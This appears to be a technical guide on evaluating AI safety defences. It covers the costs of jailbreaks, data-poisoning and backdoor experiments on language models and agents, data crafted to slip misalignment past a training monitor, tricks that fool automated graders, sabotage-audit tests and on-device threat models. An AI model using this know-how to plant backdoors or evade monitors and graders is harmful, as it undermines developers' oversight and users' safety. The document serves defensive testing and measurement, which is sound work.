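Skill made a large difference to how often a combination was universal. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the experts' 500 combinations were universal, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones, so an expert's combination was about 12 times as likely to be universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 231 and 18, making an expert's combination about 26 times as likely. The dollar figures therefore overstate what a skilled attacker with the same toolkit would need to spend.

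Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Some attackers may therefore succeed for less than $14,000. The UK AI Security Institute had found its limited jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours in June, though Anthropic updated the classifiers before FAR.AI's test and the two groups defined success differently. A buyer can reasonably use the leaderboard to rule out models that can be broken for $58, but needs a test with adaptive attacks to choose between the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test.

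## Testing defences against poisoned data and backdoors

A tester can try thousands of jailbreaks or altered images in an afternoon, because they act on a model that has finished training. Poison acts during training, so to test a defence against it, the tester usually has to plant poison in the training data, train a model on it and check what it learned. The model may also behave normally until its input contains a trigger that only the attacker knows.

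### Where poison enters and what can stop it

Anyone can publish on the public web, which makes it the most open route for getting poisoned data into a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. Developers can check provenance by recording where each file came from and storing a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The hash shows whether a file has changed since the developer approved it, but not whether it was already poisoned.

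Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and outside contractors often write them, so an attacker might get a job with a contractor. Developers can screen this data with a classifier for harmful content or use statistics to find unusual examples. *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function* (Li, 2025) proposes estimating how much each training example influences the model's behaviour. Li points out that poison often looks like clean data and that defenders rarely know the trigger in advance. Data that contains nothing harmful can also do damage. In *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models on just 100 harmless but unusual examples. The models then produced much more harmful content, and common defences failed to prevent it.

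Developers can also change the training so that a few examples have less influence. In one method, they look for examples that the model learns unusually fast, which often happens when a simple trigger reveals the answer, and then train the model to forget them.

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't do any of this, because it never sees the training data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. The company can look for signs of a backdoor in the weights or outputs. It can also try to remove one by training the model further on clean data, or by deleting parts of the network that ordinary inputs rarely use. (An attacker who gets into a phone can even add a backdoor to the model already stored there.)

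The last route needs no training. Many assistants look up documents before they answer, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) classifies attacks on these systems as poisoning. These attacks are easy to test. The tester puts a false document in a copy of the company's library, asks related questions and counts how often the assistant repeats the false claim. The obvious defence is to restrict who can add documents to the library.

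### Why these tests are expensive

For the other routes, a single trial may require a full training run. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,798 successful experiments on defences for image classifiers, which took more than 170 days of computing in total, or about an hour and a half each. Pretraining a large language model takes far longer, so few developers could repeat it for every kind of poison.

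One trial is not enough either, because results vary between runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated the same experiment ten times, the attack success rate (the share of inputs containing the trigger that activate the backdoor) fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences.

Test results also depend on the choice of trigger. A real attacker may choose a very different trigger from the ones testers plant, and a defence that finds white squares in the corner of a photograph may miss a faint pattern spread across it. Trying every possible trigger on a finished model is impractical. If a language model's vocabulary has 100,000 fragments of text, there are 10¹⁵ triggers that are three fragments long. At a million tests per second, checking them all would take about 32 years.

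Testers can save money by using small models or by resuming an existing model's training partway through. Both methods work only if the cheaper test behaves like the full one, and Souly and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether it does.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage, larger models require many more poisoned documents because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption of a fixed percentage by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on 260 billion tokens (fragments of text).

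The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained every combination of model, dataset size and amount of poison three times. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

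The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 for every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data. That model had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest models, but the extra data hardly protected it.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

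A screen can raise the number of documents that an attacker has to publish. If 250 must reach the model and the screen catches 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to publish 2,500 for 250 to get through on average. The number that gets through varies by chance, so an attacker who wants a 97% chance of getting at least 250 through would need about 2,800. The true minimum for this attack is somewhere between 100 and 250, so the screen may only have raised the number the attacker must publish to a little over 1,000.

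This calculation also assumes that the attacker keeps writing the same kind of document. If they find a style that the screen misses 90% of the time, they need only 278 documents on average, so the screen hardly increases the number needed. A developer therefore can't use a catch rate measured on known poison to work out how many documents a determined attacker would need.

A backdoor that makes an agent run malicious code would do far more harm than one that makes a model produce gibberish, and might need more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

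A more recent experiment tested whether backdoors survive that later training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) that researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with 600 million to 4 billion weights. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer, but the backdoors survived. When a file path contained a certain word, the agent built on the largest model produced the attacker's command in 92.7% of test cases. It never did so in response to ordinary requests.

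The researchers reached the 92.7% figure by generating 32 responses for each case and counting a success if any one of them contained the command. If the responses are independent, the success rate for a single response could be as low as 8%. The poisoned share of the training data was also about 600 times larger than for the 13-billion-weight model that Souly and colleagues attacked. The experiment shows that later training on clean data does not reliably remove the effects of poisoning, but it does not show that 250 documents would be enough to hijack an agent. Larger models were also more vulnerable, so a test on a small model may understate the risk to a large one.

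### Planting poison on purpose

A developer can test a defence against poisoning in five steps:

1. Decide how many records the attacker can insert, at which point, and what the trigger should make the model do. Plant that poison in a copy of the data.
2. Run the whole pipeline, from screening through every stage of training to the final version of the model. Include quantisation if the product uses it, because some backdoors wake only then.
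3. Measure how often the trigger works, and check accuracy on ordinary inputs. Try phrases that resemble the trigger too, as Souly and colleagues did, to see how precisely the backdoor responds.
4. Repeat the test with poison that someone has written to get past the screen.
5. Run the defence on clean data and clean models to count false alarms and lost accuracy.

The tester also needs to train a model on the poisoned data without the defence, to check that the attack works. Some of the attacks that Abad and colleagues tried hardly worked on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, even with no defence in place. A defence tested only against those attacks would have looked excellent. The same check matters for disguised poison, because the disguise may have made it harmless.

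These comparisons require many training runs. The tester needs models trained on clean data, data with ordinary poison and data with disguised poison, each with and without the defence. Training each of these six combinations three times would take 18 runs, and that would cover only one trigger and one amount of poison.

### Poison that passes the screen

Anthropic researchers automated the fourth step. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), they asked Claude for fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its real training data. Claude could practise against that monitor, and it succeeded when given enough attempts. Most of the successful data hid the bad behaviour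 in fiction and role-play.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues describe the contest as deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. Being able to practise against a screen gives an attacker a big advantage. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web normally cannot find out whether a developer's private screen caught it, and may wait months for the finished model to appear. A contractor who learns which of their examples the developer rejected is in a much better position, as is anyone who can download the same screen. The results therefore apply more to poisoned fine-tuning data than to poisoned web pages, though a developer could use the examples that Claude found to improve screens for either.

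If a company lets customers fine-tune its models, outsiders can also upload poisoned data directly. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that OpenAI's GPT models remained vulnerable to this despite moderation systems.

### Clean data that strengthens poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where diluting poisoned data with clean data made the poison more effective. Testers who save money by training a model on the suspicious data alone may therefore see no harm and wrongly assume that the diluted data is also safe.

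In one experiment, the researchers told a language model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction about German. After training on the mixture, the second copy replied in German to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

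They found a smaller effect with harmful behaviour. In each poisoned example, an assistant was instructed to care only about passing and cheated to satisfy the criteria for grading its work. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when 80% of the training examples were clean. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a test without the special instruction would have missed the problem.

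An image classifier showed the same effect. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier also trained on correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers put the patch on new pictures of those four digits, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. The figure rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data.

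Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (writing number lists, say) and the trigger, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the bad behaviour. It links the behaviour mainly to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and so shows little of it in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule that link out, leaving the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where the share of the behaviour that appears with the trigger is

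L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a.

With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general questions and answers, the German backdoor disappeared.

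The formula doesn't explain everything, since one model learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The experiments used small models and poison the researchers had built themselves, and nobody has shown the effect in the pretraining of a large model. In earlier work the researchers cite, clean data sometimes made no difference and sometimes weakened the poison. Because the results vary, a developer can't predict a dataset's effect by testing it alone and has to train on the mixture that the real model will use. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that mark where data came from, such as a distinctive template, before mixing it with other data, but they haven't tested this.

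### What published tests leave out

Research on backdoor defences mostly covers image classifiers and has serious gaps. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. By contrast, Tramèr and colleagues found that by 2020 nearly all new defences against adversarial examples were tested against one.

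Researchers tested more than 73% of the backdoor defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10's small photographs, but only about 20% on ImageNet, which is larger and more realistic. The attacks were often old too, and the two most common dated from 2017. Both use easily visible triggers and change the labels of the poisoned images. Researchers rarely tested clean-label attacks, which keep the labels correct and in which a person checking the data would notice nothing wrong. Only nine papers measured how well an attack was hidden, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

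Abad and colleagues then tested 15 of the defences themselves. They used five attacks, four classifier designs and three image sets, and poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data. The table gives results for six defences on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The attack success rates are averages with 0.5% of the training images poisoned. The last column shows how well the defended classifiers did on ordinary images when none of the training data was poisoned.

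| Defence | When it acts | Attack success rate | Accuracy with no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | After training | 66.8% | 82.4% |
| PDB | During training | 34.3% | 71.6% |
| NAD | After training | 32.0% | 68.3% |
| I-BAU | After training | 24.6% | 39.6% |
| Metasift | Before training | 8.3% | 12.6% |
| AIBD | After training | 0.0% | 3.6% |

AIBD stopped the backdoor completely but left classifiers almost useless. It would have ranked first in a paper that reported only the attack success rate. Of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, fewer than half reported accuracy on clean inputs, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

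The ranking of defences also changed with the dataset. On ImageNet, Metasift was the only defence that worked well, with attack success rates of at most 1% and accuracy between about 66% and 80%. The others either left the backdoor working or made the classifier far less accurate, and some failed to finish within the time limit. A company choosing a defence from the CIFAR-100 results would have rejected Metasift.

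Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably made several defences look less effective than they could be. They recommend that researchers put the same effort into tuning every defence they compare. A company would tune the settings to its own data, though it can't tune them against a trigger it has never seen.

Their other guidelines follow from the gaps they found. Testers should choose varied models, data and attacks instead of adding more of the same kind, and should always include an adaptive attacker. They should repeat each experiment and report the average, the spread, the running time and the effect on clean models. They should also include some simple attacks, because a defence built for sophisticated attacks may not stop crude ones. On CIFAR-100, the simplest attack succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defence in the study,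 which sorts training images into compatible groups.

### False alarms on clean models

To test a detector that inspects finished models, the tester needs a set of backdoored models to measure the detection rate and a set of clean models to measure the false positive rate. Abad and colleagues planted backdoors in ten models and tried to identify them with three detectors. Success depended heavily on the attack, and a clean-label attack called Narcissus evaded the detectors.

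Most downloaded models are probably clean, so even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, for example, a tester needs at least 59 clean models, which is more than most tests include, even if none of them causes a false alarm.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit for new models in a similar way. They trained three models to sabotage the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The result is encouraging but rests on very few models. With only two harmless models, the false positive rate could still be as high as 78% at the same level of confidence. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, but an attacker who plants a backdoor would try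 to hide it.

### Guarantees from partition and vote

For some classifiers, a developer can prove that a limited number of poisoned records won't change an answer. The developer divides the training records into separate groups, trains one model on each group and has the models vote on every input. Each poisoned record goes into only one group, so it can change at most one model's vote.

Suppose 34 models vote for "stop sign" and 12 for the runner-up, "speed limit". Each poisoned record can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After ten such records the result is 24 to 22, and "stop sign" still wins. An eleventh makes it 23 to 23. The answer therefore tolerates 11 poisoned records if ties go to the original winner, or 10 if ties go against it. In general, a winner with n₁ votes and a runner-up with n₂ can tolerate (n₁ − n₂)/2 records in the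 first case and (n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2 in the second, both rounded down.

The proof depends on details that a tester should check. The rule that assigns a record to a group must depend only on that record, for example by using its hash. If the developer assigned records in order, inserting one could shift all the later records into different groups and affect every model. Retraining a model on the same data must also give the same result. Replacing a record counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two groups, so a limit of 11 insertions allows only five replacements. If all the models start from the same downloaded model, a backdoor in it could change every vote.

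Testers can look for bugs by attacking within the certified limit, as with certified image classifiers. They insert poisoned data, retrain the affected models and check that no certified answer changes.

The guarantee becomes harder to provide as the amount of poison grows. To tolerate the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, the winner would need to be at least 500 votes ahead, which requires at least 500 models. If the developer divided the largest training set in their experiments equally, each model would learn from about 520 million tokens instead of 260 billion. Each would be a very weak language model, and the developer would have to run all 500 for every answer. Partition and vote is much more practical for a classifier that can learn its task from a small share of the data.

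## Reading the results of a test

Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.1% for Claude Fable 5.1, while Nasr and colleagues reported 71% for the PIGuard filter. These figures cannot be compared directly, because the first is the share of single attempts that succeeded and the second is the share of tasks on which a search succeeded within 800 queries. To judge such a figure, a reader needs to know what the testers counted, how many trials they ran, how they decided that a trial had succeeded, and how much ordinary use the defence blocked.

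### Attempts, goals and attackers

Besides the rates per attempt and per goal, testers can calculate a rate per attacker, and the three can differ widely. Suppose 50 people each make 100 attempts at each of eight forbidden questions, and 200 of the 40,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 0.5%. If six of the eight questions were answered at least once, the rate per goal is 75%. If the testers count an attacker as successful after getting answers to more than five questions, and two people did so, the rate per attacker is 4%. A provider that expects 1,000 attackers of similar skill and patience should plan for about 40 of them to succeed, an estimate it could not get from the other two rates.

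The rate per goal rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1%, this comes to 63% over 100 attempts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this effect behind a published claim that one jailbreak method was better than another. The newer method scored 89% and the older one 31% on the same model, but the newer method had 392 attempts at each request (eight answers under each of 49 settings) and the older one had a single attempt. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The researchers also sent a model 160 plain requests without a jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests,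 at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader. A jailbreak's score therefore means little unless the testers have also tried the plain request as many times.

The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on the same 50 requests. One attack rewrote the request and scored 64% with up to 25 answers per original request. The other placed the request inside a nested story and scored 32% with one answer. When both had at most five answers, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

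*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much stricter definition to measure reliability, counting a jailbreak as successful only if it works in all k attempts. With a 50% chance per attempt, an attacker succeeds at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, but succeeds all five times only 3% of the time.

### Why attempts are often not independent

The 63% figure is based on every attempt having the same 1% chance of success, but some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose 90% of requests never work and the other 10% work on one attempt in ten. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on only about 10% of the requests. An attacker who wants any forbidden answer and picks a new request at random each time still has a 63% chance of getting one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models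 under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats these as separate cases for the same reason.

Attempts can also be near copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that made 100 attempts per request, all with the same text and with the model's randomness switched off. The answers differed only because of small irregularities in how the hardware grouped the work. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means the answers varied, while a result near 0.01 would mean 100 attempts were worth about one.

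Attackers who learn as they go raise the success rate, as the contests run by Jain and colleagues showed. A provider that bans accounts lowers it. The formula can therefore be wrong in either direction, so testers should measure how success grows with the number of attempts and publish the curve.

Testers can use stored results to calculate much of how success depends on the number of attempts. If 4 of 100 stored attempts at a request succeeded, a random sample of ten attempts includes at least one success 35% of the time. If the 100 attempts are put in random order, the first success comes on average at attempt 101/5, or about the twentieth.

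### What chance alone can do

A test with no successes doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 100 trials without a success, a true rate of about 3% is therefore still plausible. Timm and colleagues give a slightly higher upper limit of 3.7% for zero successes in 100 trials because they use a two-sided interval.

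For other results, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses for its jailbreak results. If a share s of n trials succeeded, the 95% interval is

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 76 successes in 100, this gives a range of about 67% to 83%. If the same attack succeeded 68 times in 100 against a second defence, the testers would not have shown that the second defence was better, because chance could easily produce a difference of eight successes.

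The interval is too narrow if the trials are not independent. Suppose the 100 trials were 25 requests tried four times each, and each request either always worked or never did. The testers would have learned only that 19 of 25 requests worked. The rate is still 76%, but the interval widens to between 57% and 89%. Successful jailbreaks can also overlap. When Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of breaking a model, they discount jailbreaks built from nearly the same techniques, because variations on one idea expose the same weakness.

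None of these intervals allows for a better attack that nobody has tried yet.

### The classifier counts again

In Anthropic's bounty programmes, participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the separate prompt and answer classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier that replaced them. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt, but their counts work out at 2.1.

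To see how easily chance could produce such a difference, suppose that the two systems were equally hard to break per query. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each vulnerability had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. Given 15 vulnerabilities in total, the chance that the exchange classifier had two or fewer is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25.

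A result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about a quarter of the time even if it were no better than the old one. The 95% interval for the comparison is wide, ranging from the exchange classifier having about one-nineteenth as many vulnerabilities per query to it having about twice as many.

The final system, with 1 vulnerability in 198,000 queries, looks 3.7 times better than the first. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.15, so the counts don't establish that improvement either. They also don't show that the systems are equally strong, and the exchange classifier's design gives good reason to expect it to be harder to fool. But testers would need to find more than 50 vulnerabilities in total, with equal effort on each system, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true twofold difference at the usual 5% significance level.

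Even that calculation is generous, because it treats each vulnerability as a separate event that could have come from any query. One person may send thousands of queries while developing a single idea, then report several versions of it. If a few people found most of the 13 vulnerabilities, the count overstates the independent evidence. Programs that generate random variations also increase the number of queries, which makes the defence look stronger.

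Another problem is that Anthropic counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused. A stricter classifier refuses more requests, so more participants pass this threshold and their queries enlarge the total, even if the classifier is no harder to break. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the second protected Claude Opus 4, but Cunningham and colleagues think this difference mattered little.

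People and hours would be better units for test results. A report could state how many participants spent at least 20 hours on each system, how many of them broke it and how long each successful attack took. Anthropic published some times, but the 100 hours for the exchange classifier came from one person's own estimate.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

People can't read every answer in a test with 100,000 attempts, so a program usually grades them. The simplest grader looks for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues graded attacks that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The phrase search gave a success rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a language model that followed a rubric gave 2.7%. For one of the three models tested, they read the 50 answers that the classifier's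 scoring had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

A grader's mistakes matter much more when testers make repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and the testers sample 100 answers per goal, a safe model will appear to fail on 63% of goals, by the same formula as before. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 plain requests 100 times. The phrase check counted at least one success for every request, while the rubric grader did so for 50% of them. One researcher read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%. Even at that rate, a single refusal was a poor guide to what the model would do if asked again.

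#### How often graders agree with people

Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach very different conclusions about automated graders. In these studies, precision is the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags.

| Study | Answers that people labelled | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Mu | 400 in one set, 330 in another | The best of six graders was 92.3% accurate on the first set and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks |
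| Timm and colleagues | 600 | The grader agreed with people on 89.0%, wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones |
| Gao | 596 | A trained classifier had 83.5% precision and 97.4% recall; three general language models had recall between 6% and 65% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | 6,642 | Four graders did little better than chance on average |

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports the mildest findings. The best grader splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It also ranked highest on the second set of answers, which matters because its designers had built the first set.

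In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found much lower recall, but used small general models and did not tune their instructions. This is a good reason to distrust a small grader with untuned instructions, but weaker evidence against a large one with a detailed rubric.

The most alarming result, that graders do little better than chance, comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) and applies to hard cases, not to graders in general. People labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the obvious refusals that any grader gets right. By the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, or 22% (the paper prints the harmful and harmless percentages the wrong way round). Hard cases still matter a great deal, because a single flagged answer is often enough for an attack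 to count as having achieved its goal. In one comparison, an attack that tries thousands of random variations had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per goal instead of stopping at the first.

The 89.0% agreement that Timm and colleagues report is also slightly inflated. Reviewers rechecked only the 84 answers on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, so the recheck could raise the agreement from its original 86% but not lower it.

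#### Correcting for the errors

If testers know a grader's error rates, they can estimate the true success rate. Let r be the share of successful attacks that the grader recognises, f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags, and a the true success rate. The measured rate m is on average

m = r × a + f × (1 − a), so a = (m − f) / (r − f).

For graders that flag too many answers, Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the measured rate by the grader's precision. This works only if harmful answers are about as common in the test as they were in the labelled set. Gao's figures imply that the trained classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless answers. If 5% of a new model's answers are harmful, the classifier will flag about 20%. Multiplying by the precision of 0.835 gives 17%, while the formula above recovers the true 5%.

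A grader can also make different errors on different models, so using the same grader on two models does not make the comparison fair. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed on exactly half the requests against each of two systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, it recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, so the second system wrongly appears less safe.

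Missed successes may have affected FAR.AI's leaderboard. In biology, its grader missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks people had identified. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would then score about 67% on average, below the 75% FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, perhaps partly because of the grader. But the 33% comes from only 60 answers, and the grader may mostly miss the weaker ones. Ten biology jailbreaks did pass the threshold against an older model, Grok 4.3.

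#### Fooling the grader

Changing an answer's style can change its grade even when the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers as stories and asked a person to confirm that they were as harmful as before. One grader then missed 36% of the harmful answers, up from 12%. Another grader, the most accurate of the four on the original answers, missed every harmful answer when the researchers put harmless text before and after it.

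Gao found that adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the general models' correct verdicts. The added sentence almost never changed the trained classifier's verdicts, but a white-box attack on the classifier reversed 21 of 30. In a check of 80 altered answers, the refusal misled a human reader twice. A model that habitually begins harmful answers with a refusal could therefore get a very good safety score.

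The requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a set of "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request breaks no reasonable rule, so a model that answers it hasn't failed.

### What the defence costs

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's classifiers from early 2025 refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and the final system refused 0.05%. In 10 million exchanges, that is 38,000 refusals compared with 5,000.

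These refusals are not spread evenly across topics. If all of them fell within the 1% of exchanges that concern chemistry or biology, the earlier system would block 38% of those exchanges and the later one 5%. A teacher or laboratory worker would find the earlier system almost unusable, even though its overall refusal rate is low. Some refusals stop real attacks, so 0.05% is not exactly the false positive rate. To find that rate, people must read a sample of the refused exchanges.

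A developer can make almost any filter look stronger by lowering the score at which it blocks, so testers should compare filters that refuse the same share of ordinary requests. Cunningham and colleagues set their first two systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same settings, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. Testers should therefore measure refusals on the traffic that the product will receive. They also need a large sample, because by the rule of three they would have to see no wrong refusals in about 6,000 harmless exchanges to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.05%.

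### What a test report must contain

Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues give overlapping advice on what testers should publish. Together with the problems above, it suggests this list:

- The claim under test, and the exact version and settings of the model and every filter.
- The definition of success, with the number of successes and trials per attempt, per goal and per attacker.
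- The attackers' access, feedback, skill and limits on queries, hours and money, and whether they adapted their attacks to the defence.
- The success rate at several numbers of attempts, beside the rate for plain requests repeated equally often.
- A 95% interval based on the number of independent requests or people, and the spread between repeated runs.
- The grader's version and instructions, and its error rates against human labels for each system and type of attack.
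- The share of ordinary requests that the defence blocks, any loss of accuracy, and the added computing cost.

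## What moving a model to the device protects and exposes

If the company moves its email assistant from a server to its employees' laptops, it no longer has to send anyone's mail elsewhere for processing. But every laptop now holds a copy of the model and its filter, and the security team sees much less of what happens to those copies. Whether this is an improvement depends on which asset the company most wants to protect, and from whom.

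### Three attackers on one device

Huang and colleagues sort attackers on phones by whether they control the model's input, the stored model or the running computation. A developer choosing defences also needs to know who these attackers are.

The device's owner can run any software on it, take it apart and spend months on an attack. Owners who attack usually want to copy the model, remove its safeguards or fake one of its results. They have little reason to steal the data, which is mostly their own.

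Malware is a program that someone else has got onto the device. Its author usually wants the user's data, and the program has to work within the operating system's limits or get around them.

An outsider can attack a model without touching the device it runs on. They send an email, publish a web page or put a sticker on a road sign, and the attack takes effect when the model processes it. The same person can first develop the attack on a device they own, then use it against other people's devices.

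A defence against one of these attackers often does nothing about the others. Scrambling the model file slows an owner who wants to copy it, but not malware that records the screen. App permissions restrict malware, but not the owner, who grants them. Neither measure affects a prompt injection, which reaches the model through its ordinary input.

Huang and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that an attacker controls the input, because a phone's user normally decides what to photograph or type. Their view is reasonable for a skin-cancer app, but much less so for an assistant that reads mail from strangers. They consider attacks on the running computation practical on an attacker's own phone, but harder on someone else's.

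Research on defences has concentrated on protecting the model's owner. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the defences dealt with theft of the developer's intellectual property, compared with only about a quarter of the attack papers. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial examples, but no defence paper addressed them. Developers can still use general methods such as adversarial training, though there is little published evidence on how well these work on phones.

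### The two places compared

The table lists who can attack each asset when the provider runs an ordinary server and when the whole model runs on the user's device.

| Asset | On the provider's server | On the user's device |
|---|---|---|
| The user's data | The provider's staff, intruders in its systems and, to some extent, anyone watching the network | Malware, a thief who unlocks the device, and the app's developer if the app sends data out |
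| The model's weights | Staff and intruders; customers only through queries | The owner, which includes anyone who installs the app |
| The safeguards | Users and outsiders who find an input that gets past them | The same people, plus owners who remove them |
| Correct operation | Outsiders who supply content, staff and intruders | Outsiders who supply content, malware, and owners who gain from a false result |
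| Availability | Anyone who can flood the service or cut the connection | Malware, and anyone who can make the model waste power |
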